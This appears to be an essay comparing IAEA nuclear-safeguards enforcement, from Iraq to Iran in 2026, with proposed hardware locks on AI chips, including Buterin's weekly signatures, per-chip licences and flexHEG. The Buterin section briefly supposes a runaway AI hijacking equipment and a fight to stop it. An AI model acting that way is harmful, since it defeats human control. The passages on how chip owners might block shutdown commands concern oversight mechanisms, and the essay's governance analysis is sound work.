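In Iraq the agency went far beyond reporting. The Security Council told the director general to arrange for the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless" of the country's nuclear weapons capability, and his inspectors carried this out with a special UN commission. But Iraq was a defeated country, and the agency's power to disable its nuclear programme came entirely from the Council's orders rather than the IAEA's Statute.

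Nobody specified how a case should end. By 1997 the agency had found no significant discrepancy between Iraq's account of its nuclear programme and the agency's own. The Council ended the agency's special mandate in 2007 without declaring Iraq back in compliance, and nobody made a formal finding afterwards. Director General Amano wrote to the Council in March 2010, praising Iraq's cooperation, and the sanctions ended that December. A key-holder would need a clearer rule for switching chips back on, because every week of delay would be a further penalty.

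### South Korea and Egypt

In August 2004 South Korea told the agency that its scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium four years earlier, producing about 200 milligrams. Inspectors then learned of undeclared uranium conversion and of work on plutonium separation in the 1980s. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. ElBaradei told the Board that the failure to report this work was "a matter of serious concern". The Board adopted no resolution. Its chair noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign that the experiments were continuing.

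Romania's violation had involved about 100 milligrams of plutonium, and the Board had called that non-compliance and informed the Security Council. The materials were different, but both amounts were tiny and both governments were cooperating. Politics may explain some of the difference in treatment. Findlay describes South Korea lobbying hard in Washington to avoid being put in the same category as North Korea and Iran. American officials were divided. Some wanted to protect an ally, while John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, suggested reporting South Korea, which others suspected was meant to make it easier to report Iran.

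Egypt's case began when safeguards staff read about undeclared work in Egyptian scientific papers. In February 2005 ElBaradei reported that Egypt had failed to declare items including uranium metal, thorium, fuel rods and the design of a pilot plant. Some of the activities were 15 to 40 years old. The Board again endorsed a chair's summary and made no finding. ElBaradei, who is Egyptian, blamed sloppiness and poor oversight.

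Carlson defends the outcome in both cases. He blames badly trained staff and weak regulators, and thinks the Board could reasonably be satisfied that neither state was diverting material. Goldschmidt calls the decision on South Korea "an unfortunate precedent" and says politics at least partly motivated it. He argues in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that years of undeclared nuclear work cannot be a small reporting mistake. South Korea had also refused the agency's requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003.

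Carlson's distinction is sensible, but it does not explain why the Council could not at least have received the reports for information, as it had with Romania and Libya. Findlay recommends doing this in all such cases. Iran used the inconsistency to argue that the Board was treating it unfairly.

### North Korea, from the missing plutonium to the bomb

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and had eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but took more than six years. It declared its nuclear material and sites on 4 May 1992, and the first inspectors arrived three weeks later.

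Inspectors' samples of the plutonium that North Korea had declared showed that it was irradiated at a time that did not fit the declaration. North Korea must have reprocessed used fuel, meaning chemically separated plutonium from it, at least once before without declaring it. The gap that the inspectors first found was 60 grams, below the 100 grams that would technically count as a discrepancy, so a fixed threshold would have let the case pass. According to Findlay, the safeguards staff debated at some length whether to tell the director general. Heinonen, then an inspector, argued that they should because North Korea had been so evasive.

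Blix spent the second half of 1992 trying to give North Korea a way out. He held talks with its officials and telephoned his chief inspector at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex, to tell him to get the North Koreans to declare two suspected waste sites. In December he asked for "visits" to the sites because "inspections" sounded more threatening. By February 1993 he had asked for a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine programme, and North Korea had refused.

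He reported the refusal to a closed meeting of the Board on 22 February. There, for the first time in the agency's history, governors saw American intelligence, including satellite images of a trench that ran from a laboratory to an underground waste tank. The North Korean ambassador called the images fake. The Board unanimously declared access to the sites "essential and urgent" but did not yet find a violation.

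On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, though it suspended the decision in June. The Board made its finding on 1 April by 28 votes to two, with China and Libya against, and reported the case to the Security Council within a week. On 11 May the Council adopted a resolution that "called upon" North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. China had opposed any stronger wording.

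A year later North Korea began removing fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from verifying the reactor's history. The Board suspended technical assistance on 10 June 1994, and North Korea left the agency on 13 June. The agency maintained that the safeguards agreement was still binding, but it could check only what North Korea allowed.

The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze five nuclear facilities in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations. Inspectors monitored the freeze. The deal also gave the IAEA leverage that its Statute had not, because North Korea would not receive key parts for the new reactors until the agency certified that the country was in full compliance. The agency never had to make that judgment, because the deal fell apart before construction reached that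 point.

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and withdrew from the NPT the next month. In February 2003 the Board found it in further non-compliance and again reported it to the Security Council, whose members could not agree on a response. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. The Council imposed sanctions five days later, thirteen and a half years after the Board's first report.

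The agency did its part well. It caught a false declaration within months, from a few grams of material, and the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by a large majority. It is less clear whether a stronger agency would have stopped North Korea. The one sanction the Board tried did little harm to North Korea, which then left the agency, and a harsher one might only have made it leave sooner. The freeze did keep the Yongbyon reactor shut for about eight years, and inspectors at the site could confirm this. The freeze might not have happened without the inspectors' findings in 1992.

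### Judging the agency by its own job

Punishing violations was mostly the Security Council's responsibility, so the IAEA should also be judged on detection, where its record is mixed. Before 1991 inspectors concentrated on what states had declared, and Iraq built a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. Since then the agency has also used satellite images, published research and intelligence from governments. States that accept the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, must also give it more information and wider access. These changes helped with Egypt, but the agency learned of Libya's programme only when Libya announced it.

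Deterrence is difficult to measure because nobody can count the violations that states decided not to commit, but how hard states try to avoid a report is some indirect evidence. South Korea's lobbying is one example, and Egypt's response to an inspection finding is another. After inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt in 2007 and 2008, its ambassador sent ElBaradei an angry letter accusing the agency of incompetence or bad faith. ElBaradei answered that unless Egypt withdrew the letter, he would give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's own incompetence. A conciliatory letter arrived within days. Libya, which was already giving up its programme, wanted an assurance that no Council member would use the Board's report as grounds for an attack. All three states cared about their standing with other governments. North Korea apparently cared less, and exposure alone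 did not change its behaviour.

The agency can also reassure governments. In 2007, after three years of checks, it concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use, which closed the matter. Iraq shows how much this reassurance depends on governments accepting the agency's findings. In 1997 Blix informally suggested to Council members that Iraq had met its nuclear disarmament goals. The United States resisted because this would have strengthened the case for lifting sanctions, and an American official travelled to Vienna several times to contest the issues that the agency wanted to close. France, Russia and China asked the agency to stop searching for past work and only monitor. Blix's staff refused both sides' demands. After the invasion in 2003, a search led by the United States found no weapons of mass destruction.

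## Iran from 2002 to 2026: detection, a report and a divided Security Council

The Board has reported Iran to the Security Council twice, in February 2006 and in September 2026. The Council imposed sanctions ten months after the first report. The second has so far led to a meeting but no new measures. Between the two reports, governments tried a procedure that could restore sanctions without risking a Russian or Chinese veto. Israel and the United States also bombed sites that the inspectors had been checking.

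### The first report

In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran had built nuclear facilities without telling the IAEA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, former American officials say Washington already knew about some of this work. Inspectors reached the sites in February 2003. By November ElBaradei could list undeclared uranium imports, tests of gas centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed), laser enrichment experiments and the separation of some plutonium.

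The Board did not report any of this to the Council in 2003, because Iran had made a deal with Britain, France and Germany (the E3) that October. Iran promised to suspend enrichment, sign the Additional Protocol and cooperate with the investigation. The deal mostly held until August 2005, when Iran resumed uranium conversion, the step before enrichment. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance but delayed reporting it to the Council to give Iran more time. In January 2006 Iran announced that it would restart centrifuge research at Natanz, and on 4 February the Board reported Iran to the Council. Two days later Iran said it would stop applying the Additional Protocol, so the inspectors lost some of their access before the Council had acted.

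The Council issued a non-binding statement in March 2006, then adopted six resolutions by 2010. The first ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and four later ones imposed or tightened sanctions. Russia and China could have vetoed any of the resolutions but did not. Iran ignored most of the demands and kept enriching. It did not tell the agency about another enrichment plant, at Fordow, until September 2009, when it was already building the plant.

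The demands had also grown. ElBaradei had reported that Iran had corrected its original breaches, but the Board also wanted a halt to enrichment and wider access. Iran's safeguards agreement required neither, though the Council later made both compulsory. It was reasonable to ask more of a state that had hidden so much, but it meant that correcting the breaches no longer closed the case. A key-holder's rule for switching chips back on would have to specify whether correcting the violation is enough.

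### The veto in reverse

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the five permanent members of the Council and Germany. Iran accepted extra monitoring and strict limits on enrichment. For example, it could hold at most 300 kilograms of uranium in gas form, enriched to no more than 3.67%. In return, the Council ended its sanctions on 16 January 2016, after the agency had confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps.

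If Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect, dealt with this through a procedure called "snapback":

1. A country in the deal notifies the Council that Iran is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
2. The Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution within 30 days, the old sanctions return.

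A permanent member could therefore use its veto to end Iran's sanctions relief but not to preserve it. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto in 1946, whereas Resolution 2231 kept it but had the Council vote on whether to continue the relief, not on whether to reimpose sanctions. Requiring weekly signatures for AI chips would reverse the default in the same way. The snapback mechanism was due to expire in October 2025.

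The first attempt to use snapback, the nuclear deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, failed. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, although official reports until July 2019 indicated that Iran was keeping to it. In August 2020 his administration triggered snapback. The Security Council's president, the Indonesian ambassador, replied that a country that had left the deal could not use its procedures, and most members agreed. The United States still declared the sanctions restored, and the next administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

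Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since July 2019. The E3 triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism expired. They offered Iran more time if it resumed cooperation with the agency, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious talks. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, the vote on 19 September to continue the relief was four in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one failed without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which lost by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

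Russia rejected this. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," its delegate said, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. In October, China, Iran and Russia argued in a letter that the E3 had stopped meeting their own commitments and had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. They added that the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme had ended on 18 October. The argument about the dispute procedure has some basis. The E3 invoked the procedure in January 2020, but the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that any government then acted under it. Britain's reading, that the resolution required only a participant's notification, still seems closer to the text.

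It may matter more that most of the Council opposed the United States in 2020 and backed the E3 in 2025. The supposedly automatic procedure worked only when a majority accepted it.

Sanctions also need people to monitor and supervise them. On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to renew the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions on Iran. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal. They also opposed reviving the committee that supervises the sanctions, according to Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*. Snapback had restored the sanctions, but permanent members could still veto the panel that would monitor them. A chip lock would not have this weakness,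 since it works however a government interprets the law.

### A finding, and an attack the next day

The second dispute began with man-made uranium particles that inspectors found at three places Iran had never declared. The agency reported these findings from November 2019. The Board passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 demanding cooperation, without finding Iran in non-compliance. In 2023 Iran gave a possible explanation for the particles at one of the places, which settled that question. Rafael Grossi, the current director general, told the Board in June 2025 that Iran had repeatedly given no credible answers about the others and had tried to clean up the sites.

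On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. As in 2005, it delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council, and the E3 and the United States described the delay as a final opportunity for Iran. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant. Israel attacked Iran the next day and the United States joined on 21 June, so diplomacy based on the finding never had time to work.

Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation.

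Inspectors nearly regained access that autumn. On 9 September Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every nuclear site, including the bombed ones. On 20 November, after the sanctions had returned, the Board voted 19 to three, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for its uranium, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day.

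### The war of 2026 and the second report

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The agency stopped almost all its work in the country. It had already lost track of the nuclear material at the sites bombed in 2025, and Grossi reported that this was now true of every declared site. A Board resolution on 10 June demanded information and access but made no new finding.

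That month Iran and the United States seemed close to a settlement. Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reports that Grossi said the deal required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted key sites would stay closed until a final agreement. No final agreement followed. The Associated Press (2026) reported from Vienna, where the Board was meeting, that in the second week of September the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

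On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran by 23 votes to three, with Russia, China and Niger against, eight abstentions and one member not voting. The UK government (2026) told the Board that the Statute obliged it to report the finding of June 2025, and that the Board had twice deferred this duty to give Iran time. This is the strict reading of Article XII.C, but if the Board can delay a report for fifteen months, the duty seems largely discretionary.

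| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence | August 2002 | November 2019 |
| Non-compliance finding | 24 September 2005 | 12 June 2025 |
| Report to the Security Council | 4 February 2006 | 9 September 2026 |
| From finding to report | Just over four months | Nearly fifteen months |
| Council's response | Six resolutions by 2010, four of them with sanctions | A meeting on 27 October 2026; no new measures so far |

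The Council is unlikely to do more, because Russia and China can veto any measure. In a joint statement with Iran, they said that the Board's decision "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026), from Iranian state media, reports that Russia considers the subject closed since October 2025 and rejected the legality of the meeting on 27 October.

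Both countries had let the Council act in 2006. In a General Assembly debate on their September veto, China's delegate attributed the impasse to the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and two rounds of strikes during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

The Council also has less left to impose. In the Western view, the sanctions of 2006 to 2010 are already back in force, and nobody can use snapback again. The report therefore came a year after the main penalty, instead of ten months before it as in 2006. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that observers have seen the referral as largely symbolic.

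### The missing uranium

The agency's last estimate is that on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, if Iran decided to build them. News reports sometimes give the figure as Iran's current stockpile, but the agency cannot establish how much remains, in what form or where, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month. In March 2026 Araghchi said the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it, which may be true, but no inspector has been able to check.

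By November 2026 inspectors were visiting only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently from 12 to 15 September. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential agency report of 13 November. According to the report, Iran refused to discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, but promised to resume them when conditions allowed. The agency suggested a gradual return and wrote that it still did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day Israel attacked.

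A return to verification probably depends more on the United States and Iran than on the Security Council. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. By 9 November the two governments were quietly negotiating again, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026).

### Who closed the doors

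Iran says the attacks caused the loss of access. It argues that its safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime, and that inspecting bombed sites under threat of more bombing is "materially impracticable". It also fears that information about its programme will reach its enemies. In November it complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for such information. A foreign ministry spokesman denied any non-compliance and said the supposed violation was a result of the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

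The United States and the E3 reply that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In a joint statement that the UK government (2026) published in September, they said that there was no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out and that the agency could return at short notice. In November they accused Iran of "stonewalling".

Iran's claim that the violation stems from the attacks does not fit the dates. The Board made its finding, on questions open since 2019, the day before the first bombs fell. War also does not rule out every inspection, since inspectors were at Bushehr within days of September's exchange of strikes. But Bushehr is undamaged and runs on Russian fuel, and Iran lets inspectors in there at Russia's insistence, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran. In June 2025, the agency itself had judged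 Iran too dangerous for its staff.

The worry about leaks is harder to dismiss. The Board's resolution of November 2025 asked Grossi to include the locations of Iran's enriched uranium in his quarterly reports. Those reports go to member states, including the United States, which had just bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The November 2026 report was confidential, but the Associated Press had seen it by the day it went out. An attacker could therefore have used a truthful declaration to choose targets. This doesn't show that inspectors passed anything to Iran's enemies, and it doesn't excuse Iran from its obligations. A register of AI data centres that let inspectors count chips would likewise show an attacker where the chips are.

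### Delay and force

The procedure was so slow that the questions about the particles were almost six years old when the Board finally found non-compliance in June 2025. Over the same period, Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew to more than twenty times what the 2015 deal had allowed. This growth broke the deal but not the safeguards agreement, which does not forbid enrichment. Even so, it made the unanswered questions much more dangerous.

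The veto explains only part of the delay. The E3 declared in January 2020 that Iran was not meeting its commitments, and they could use a procedure that no veto could block. They waited more than five years to use it because they hoped to negotiate, and perhaps because they could use it only once. A faster procedure would not have helped much while the E3 preferred to wait.

The strikes worked quickly by comparison, wrecking the enrichment plants within days. In March 2026 the US director of national intelligence testified that Iran had not resumed enriching. But the agency, which had once measured the stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram, no longer knew where it was. Anadolu reported that in September 2026 Britain told the Security Council that Iran was accelerating enrichment. This is hard to reconcile with the US testimony in March, and there were no inspectors in the enrichment plants to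 check.

The harm done by delay favours quick enforcement that no single power can block, but the loss of access favours keeping enforcement well away from the inspectors, who need the state's permission to work. A key-holder could stop chips quickly and leave the buildings standing, but a state might still cut access, as Iran also did after much milder steps than bombing. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol after being reported to the Security Council in 2006, had the agency's cameras for the 2015 deal removed after a critical resolution in 2022, and ended the Cairo agreement after another such resolution in 2025. The agency had imposed no penalty itself, so inspectors whose own organisation had just shut down a country's data centres could expect even less cooperation.

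However, a country that expelled a key-holder's inspectors could lose that key-holder's next signature, so it would have a reason to let them stay. Iran had little such reason by late 2025, because the sanctions were already back and its enrichment plants were in ruins.

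## Chips that stop without permission: Buterin's weekly signatures and the selective alternatives

Vitalik Buterin proposed weekly signatures in January 2025 as a fallback in case milder rules fail. Critics in AI safety had told him that superintelligent AI might be only a few years away, so building defences would not be enough unless somebody also slowed the dangerous work. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, answered that he would start by making people who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable for the damage it does, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. If he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would choose a lock on AI hardware.

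Buterin's proposal would put a small security chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer devices. The chip would let a machine keep running only if it received signatures every week from all three of the major international bodies in charge, at least one of which must have no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the bodies could not authorise one machine without authorising all of them. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment, so that people have time to prepare.

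### One week with the lock

Buterin describes the lock in a few sentences and gives no timetable, but an ordinary week would presumably go something like this:

1. Each of the three bodies decides that the machines may continue, signs a short message naming the coming week, and publishes its signature.
2. Data centres download the three signatures and pass them to their machines. The signatures are identical everywhere, so an operator does not have to disclose who it is or what it is running.
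3. The security chip in each machine checks the signatures against three stored public keys. It also checks that the message names the new week, so that nobody can reuse an old permission.
4. The security chip resets its timer to seven days.

Suppose one of the three bodies sees signs of danger and does not sign. The other two still publish their signatures, but the machines need all three. They keep running until their timers run out, at most a week later, and then stop in every country, whatever they are being used for. They restart only when the third body signs. To maintain a pause for a year, that body would have to refuse 52 times in a row, and the other two could do little except try to persuade it to sign.

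The body could also stop the chips without deciding to, for example if its members could not agree before the deadline. Deadlock in the Security Council protects the accused state, but deadlock in this body would stop everyone's chips, including the violator's.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a command to stop. If the chip instead runs only until its permission expires, an owner who blocks the renewal causes it to stop.

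Buterin writes that cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide a "fast-paced battle" between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it, but the delay of up to a week is a long time in such a battle. Daily signatures would shorten the delay, but they would require 365 decisions a year and create many more chances for something to go wrong.

### Why he would stop everyone

Buterin thinks militaries are the actors most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any safety law. If the same signatures authorize every chip, the signing bodies cannot exempt anyone when they sign. He also dislikes the reasoning behind export controls, which he sums up as "we trust our side, but not the other side". He would rather limit everyone equally, although a universal pause would hurt some countries more than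 others.

Despite the all-or-nothing rule, a government could still exempt its army by ordering chips made without the lock. The random inspections Buterin suggests for verifying the scheme would have to catch such chips, probably at the factory.

His other reasons are more practical. The lock would do developers little harm until somebody used it. The nuisance of going online every week for a signature would discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops. And a lock on hardware should stay useful longer than a rule about particular models. His example is SB-1047, a California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

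The last of these reasons separates his lock from most other proposals to pause AI, which depend on a threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block only the training of new models above a set amount of computation. It mentions a possible first ceiling of 10^25 operations, a figure already used in European law. The proposal combines limits built into chips with a global register of chips and legal controls on production and export, and the paper argues that a pause would fail if any of the three were missing. Some of the limits would prevent violations instead of punishing them afterwards, much as income tax is withheld from wages.

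A threshold spares the AI services that people already use, whereas Buterin's lock would stop everything on industrial chips, including a hospital's AI. But a threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train capable models with less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise it regularly, using tests of what new models can do. The panel would need considerable authority and have to work quickly.

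Buterin has continued to argue for holding the power to pause AI in reserve. In December 2025 US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new AI data centres. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (Basu, 2025) reports that Buterin preferred building a "pause button" that could later cut computing power by 90 to 99%. The two disagreed less than the headline suggests, since Buterin also saw benefits in slowing down. In late November 2026, his *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) argued against letting a supposedly responsible company race ahead to make AI safe before others catch up. According to *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 2026), he would combine openly available models and distributed defences with cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. Earlier that month, *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (Krueger,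 2026) also argued that a pause should target the chips.

### How many bodies should have to sign

The signature threshold determines how many signing bodies someone must capture to misuse the lock. They might want to stop the chips when there is no danger, or to keep them running when honest bodies would stop them. If the chips need signatures from k of n bodies to run, forcing them to keep running takes k captured bodies, while forcing a shutdown takes n − k + 1, because that leaves fewer than k to sign.

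Suppose a captor gains control of each of three bodies with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Under 3-of-3, where all three must sign, the captor can force a shutdown by controlling any one body, which has probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. To keep the chips running, the captor must control all three, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Under 2-of-3, controlling two bodies is enough for either purpose, and the probability of controlling at least two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

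| Rule | Captured bodies needed to force a shutdown | Probability | Captured bodies needed to keep chips running | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 0.271 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 0.028 | 2 | 0.028 |
| 1-of-3 | 3 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.271 |

With three bodies, any change in the threshold that makes one abuse harder makes the other easier. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 raises the chance of a forced shutdown by 0.243 and cuts the chance that captors keep the chips running by 0.027. If captors are equally likely to want either outcome, 3-of-3 is the better rule only if wrongly running the chips would be more than nine times as bad as wrongly stopping them. Someone who fears that a runaway AI would kill everyone will easily accept that, but someone more worried about blackmail or false alarms would choose 2-of-3 or add more bodies. With the same assumptions, moving from 2-of-3 to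 3-of-5 lowers both probabilities to about 0.009.

A 3-of-3 rule is also more prone to accidental shutdowns. If each body failed to sign on time in one week out of a hundred, because of a technical fault or a dispute over procedure, the world's industrial AI would lose its permission to run about three times every two years. Under 2-of-3, this would happen about once in 65 years. A grace period would help, but it would also delay a real shutdown.

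All of these figures hold only if capturing one body makes it no easier to capture another, which is doubtful. The same large states sit on the boards of most major international bodies and pay much of their budgets. A government that can pressure one body can probably pressure the others, and a single flaw in shared software could expose every key. Buterin's condition about military ties may make the bodies slightly less alike, but civilian agencies also have member governments that could pressure them.

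Even a modest common influence on the three bodies changes the results a great deal. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that one captor takes all three at once, and that otherwise each is captured independently, with the overall chance for each body still 0.1. Under 3-of-3, the probability that captors can keep the chips running rises fiftyfold, from 0.001 to about 0.05, while the probability of a forced shutdown falls from 0.271 to about 0.19. The protection that 3-of-3 seems to offer against a captor who wants the chips to run therefore depends almost entirely on the bodies being independent, and the scheme still has the weakness that any one body can stop everything.

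### Locks that can single someone out

Most other designs would let somebody choose which chips to stop. Under offline licensing, each chip needs its own licence, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing work. When the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows down until its operator gets another licence. In one version by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance.

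The licence provider, which could be the chip's manufacturer, a government or a group of governments, decides whether to renew a chip's licence. Much of the early interest in these licences came from American export controls. A seller could stop renewing the licence of a chip that turned up in the wrong country, so it might get permission to sell to customers it must now refuse. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) mentions this as a benefit for manufacturers. The buyer, however, would rely on a foreign government's continued goodwill, which helps explain China's reaction in 2025 to suspected off-switches in Nvidia chips.

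A related design checks a chip's location by having it exchange messages with trusted servers. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. A chip that cannot show it is in a permitted area goes into a restricted mode. Petrie and colleagues note that whoever runs the servers can decide which areas to permit, or stop answering a particular chip. The design may therefore be less neutral than it seems when compared with a licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could accept servers run by several states and send their messages anonymously.

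Petrie and colleagues' own design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), can move much of the decision onto the chip. It places the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. The second processor can prove facts about the chip's work to outsiders without revealing the rest, for example that a company trained a model with less than a set amount of computation. It can also enforce rules, such as a cap on the size of a training run or a requirement for regular safety tests that blocks further training if the model fails.

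Such rules would normally be the same for everyone, so their writers could not easily target one company or country. Authorities would debate a rule before it applied and would not have to judge each user every week. But somebody would still have to approve changes to the rules, and according to Petrie and colleagues, this could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. They also suggest that chips might have to install an update about every three months or stop working. If a quorum of states had to sign updates and could not agree on one, the chips would stop as they would under Buterin's lock, only more slowly.

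An owner can also voluntarily accept rules for a fixed period, in a form that it cannot undo and others can verify. Two rival states could make matching commitments this way without creating a key-holder.

| Design | What a chip needs in order to run | Who decides | Can the decider single out a user or country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's lock | The same three signatures as every other chip, each week | Three international bodies, any of which can stop all the chips | No |
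| Per-chip licence | A valid licence for that chip | The licence provider: a company, a government or several governments | Yes |
| Location restriction | Proof that it is in a permitted area | Whoever runs the trusted servers | Yes |
| flexHEG with shared rules | Work that complies with the rules on the chip | Whoever can sign new rules, up to a quorum of states | Only through the wording of a rule |
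| flexHEG with a voluntary commitment | Work that complies with the rules its owner accepted | The owner, who cannot withdraw until the period ends | No |

Fixed rules on a chip cannot take account of what people will do with its results, and no engineering will change that. A model looking for weaknesses in a computer system does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues therefore also allow for licences that an authority grants or refuses at its discretion. They suggest that each licence might need signatures from all, or a majority, of a group of governments. This would make licences harder to abuse, but also harder to issue in a dispute.

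To soften a refusal, they suggest a "baseline ruleset" that a chip falls back on when its licence expires. Small clusters and workloads that authorities had approved in advance could keep running. Adding this to Buterin's lock would let the hospital's AI keep running during a pause, and is probably the most useful improvement to his proposal. It would also bring back the question of exemptions, since somebody would have to decide which workloads to approve. If an approved workload later proved dangerous, the approval would be hard to withdraw.

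With selective, per-chip licences, a government could shut down a rival's chips while its own kept running, and it might be tempted to do so in an ordinary trade dispute. Buterin's lock is universal, so anyone who seized control of it and used it against a rival would also stop the chips at home. That would deter misuse, but not by someone with few AI chips or a private supply of unlocked ones.

### What engineers can build now

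Many AI chips already refuse to start unless their internal software carries the manufacturer's signature. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* estimated in 2024 that existing chips could support offline licensing within a year if they had three fairly common security features, and that Nvidia's widely used H100 seemed to have them. Intel already sells processors with extra features that customers pay to unlock. The harder problem is protecting these methods from the chip's owner, because their designers did not expect the owner to be the attacker.

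No one has yet built a hardware lock for AI chips that the chip's owner could not defeat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviewed 20 hardware methods for controlling AI. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, and inspectors can already visit a data centre. Checking a chip's location with software would take some engineering but no basic research. Off-switches built into the chip, remote disablement and licences enforced by hardware all still need research and development, and none has a working prototype that meets that standard.

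Ansari gives the lowest rating, "speculative", to systems in which several parties must jointly sign before a training run can start. This is the closest method in the review to Buterin's proposal. Nobody has built a prototype, and the open questions include how to manage the keys, who should hold them, and what happens when a signatory does not respond. Buterin answers only the last of these, by letting the chips stop. The questions are mostly about institutions, since the cryptography is ordinary and bodies such as ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, already look after important signing keys.

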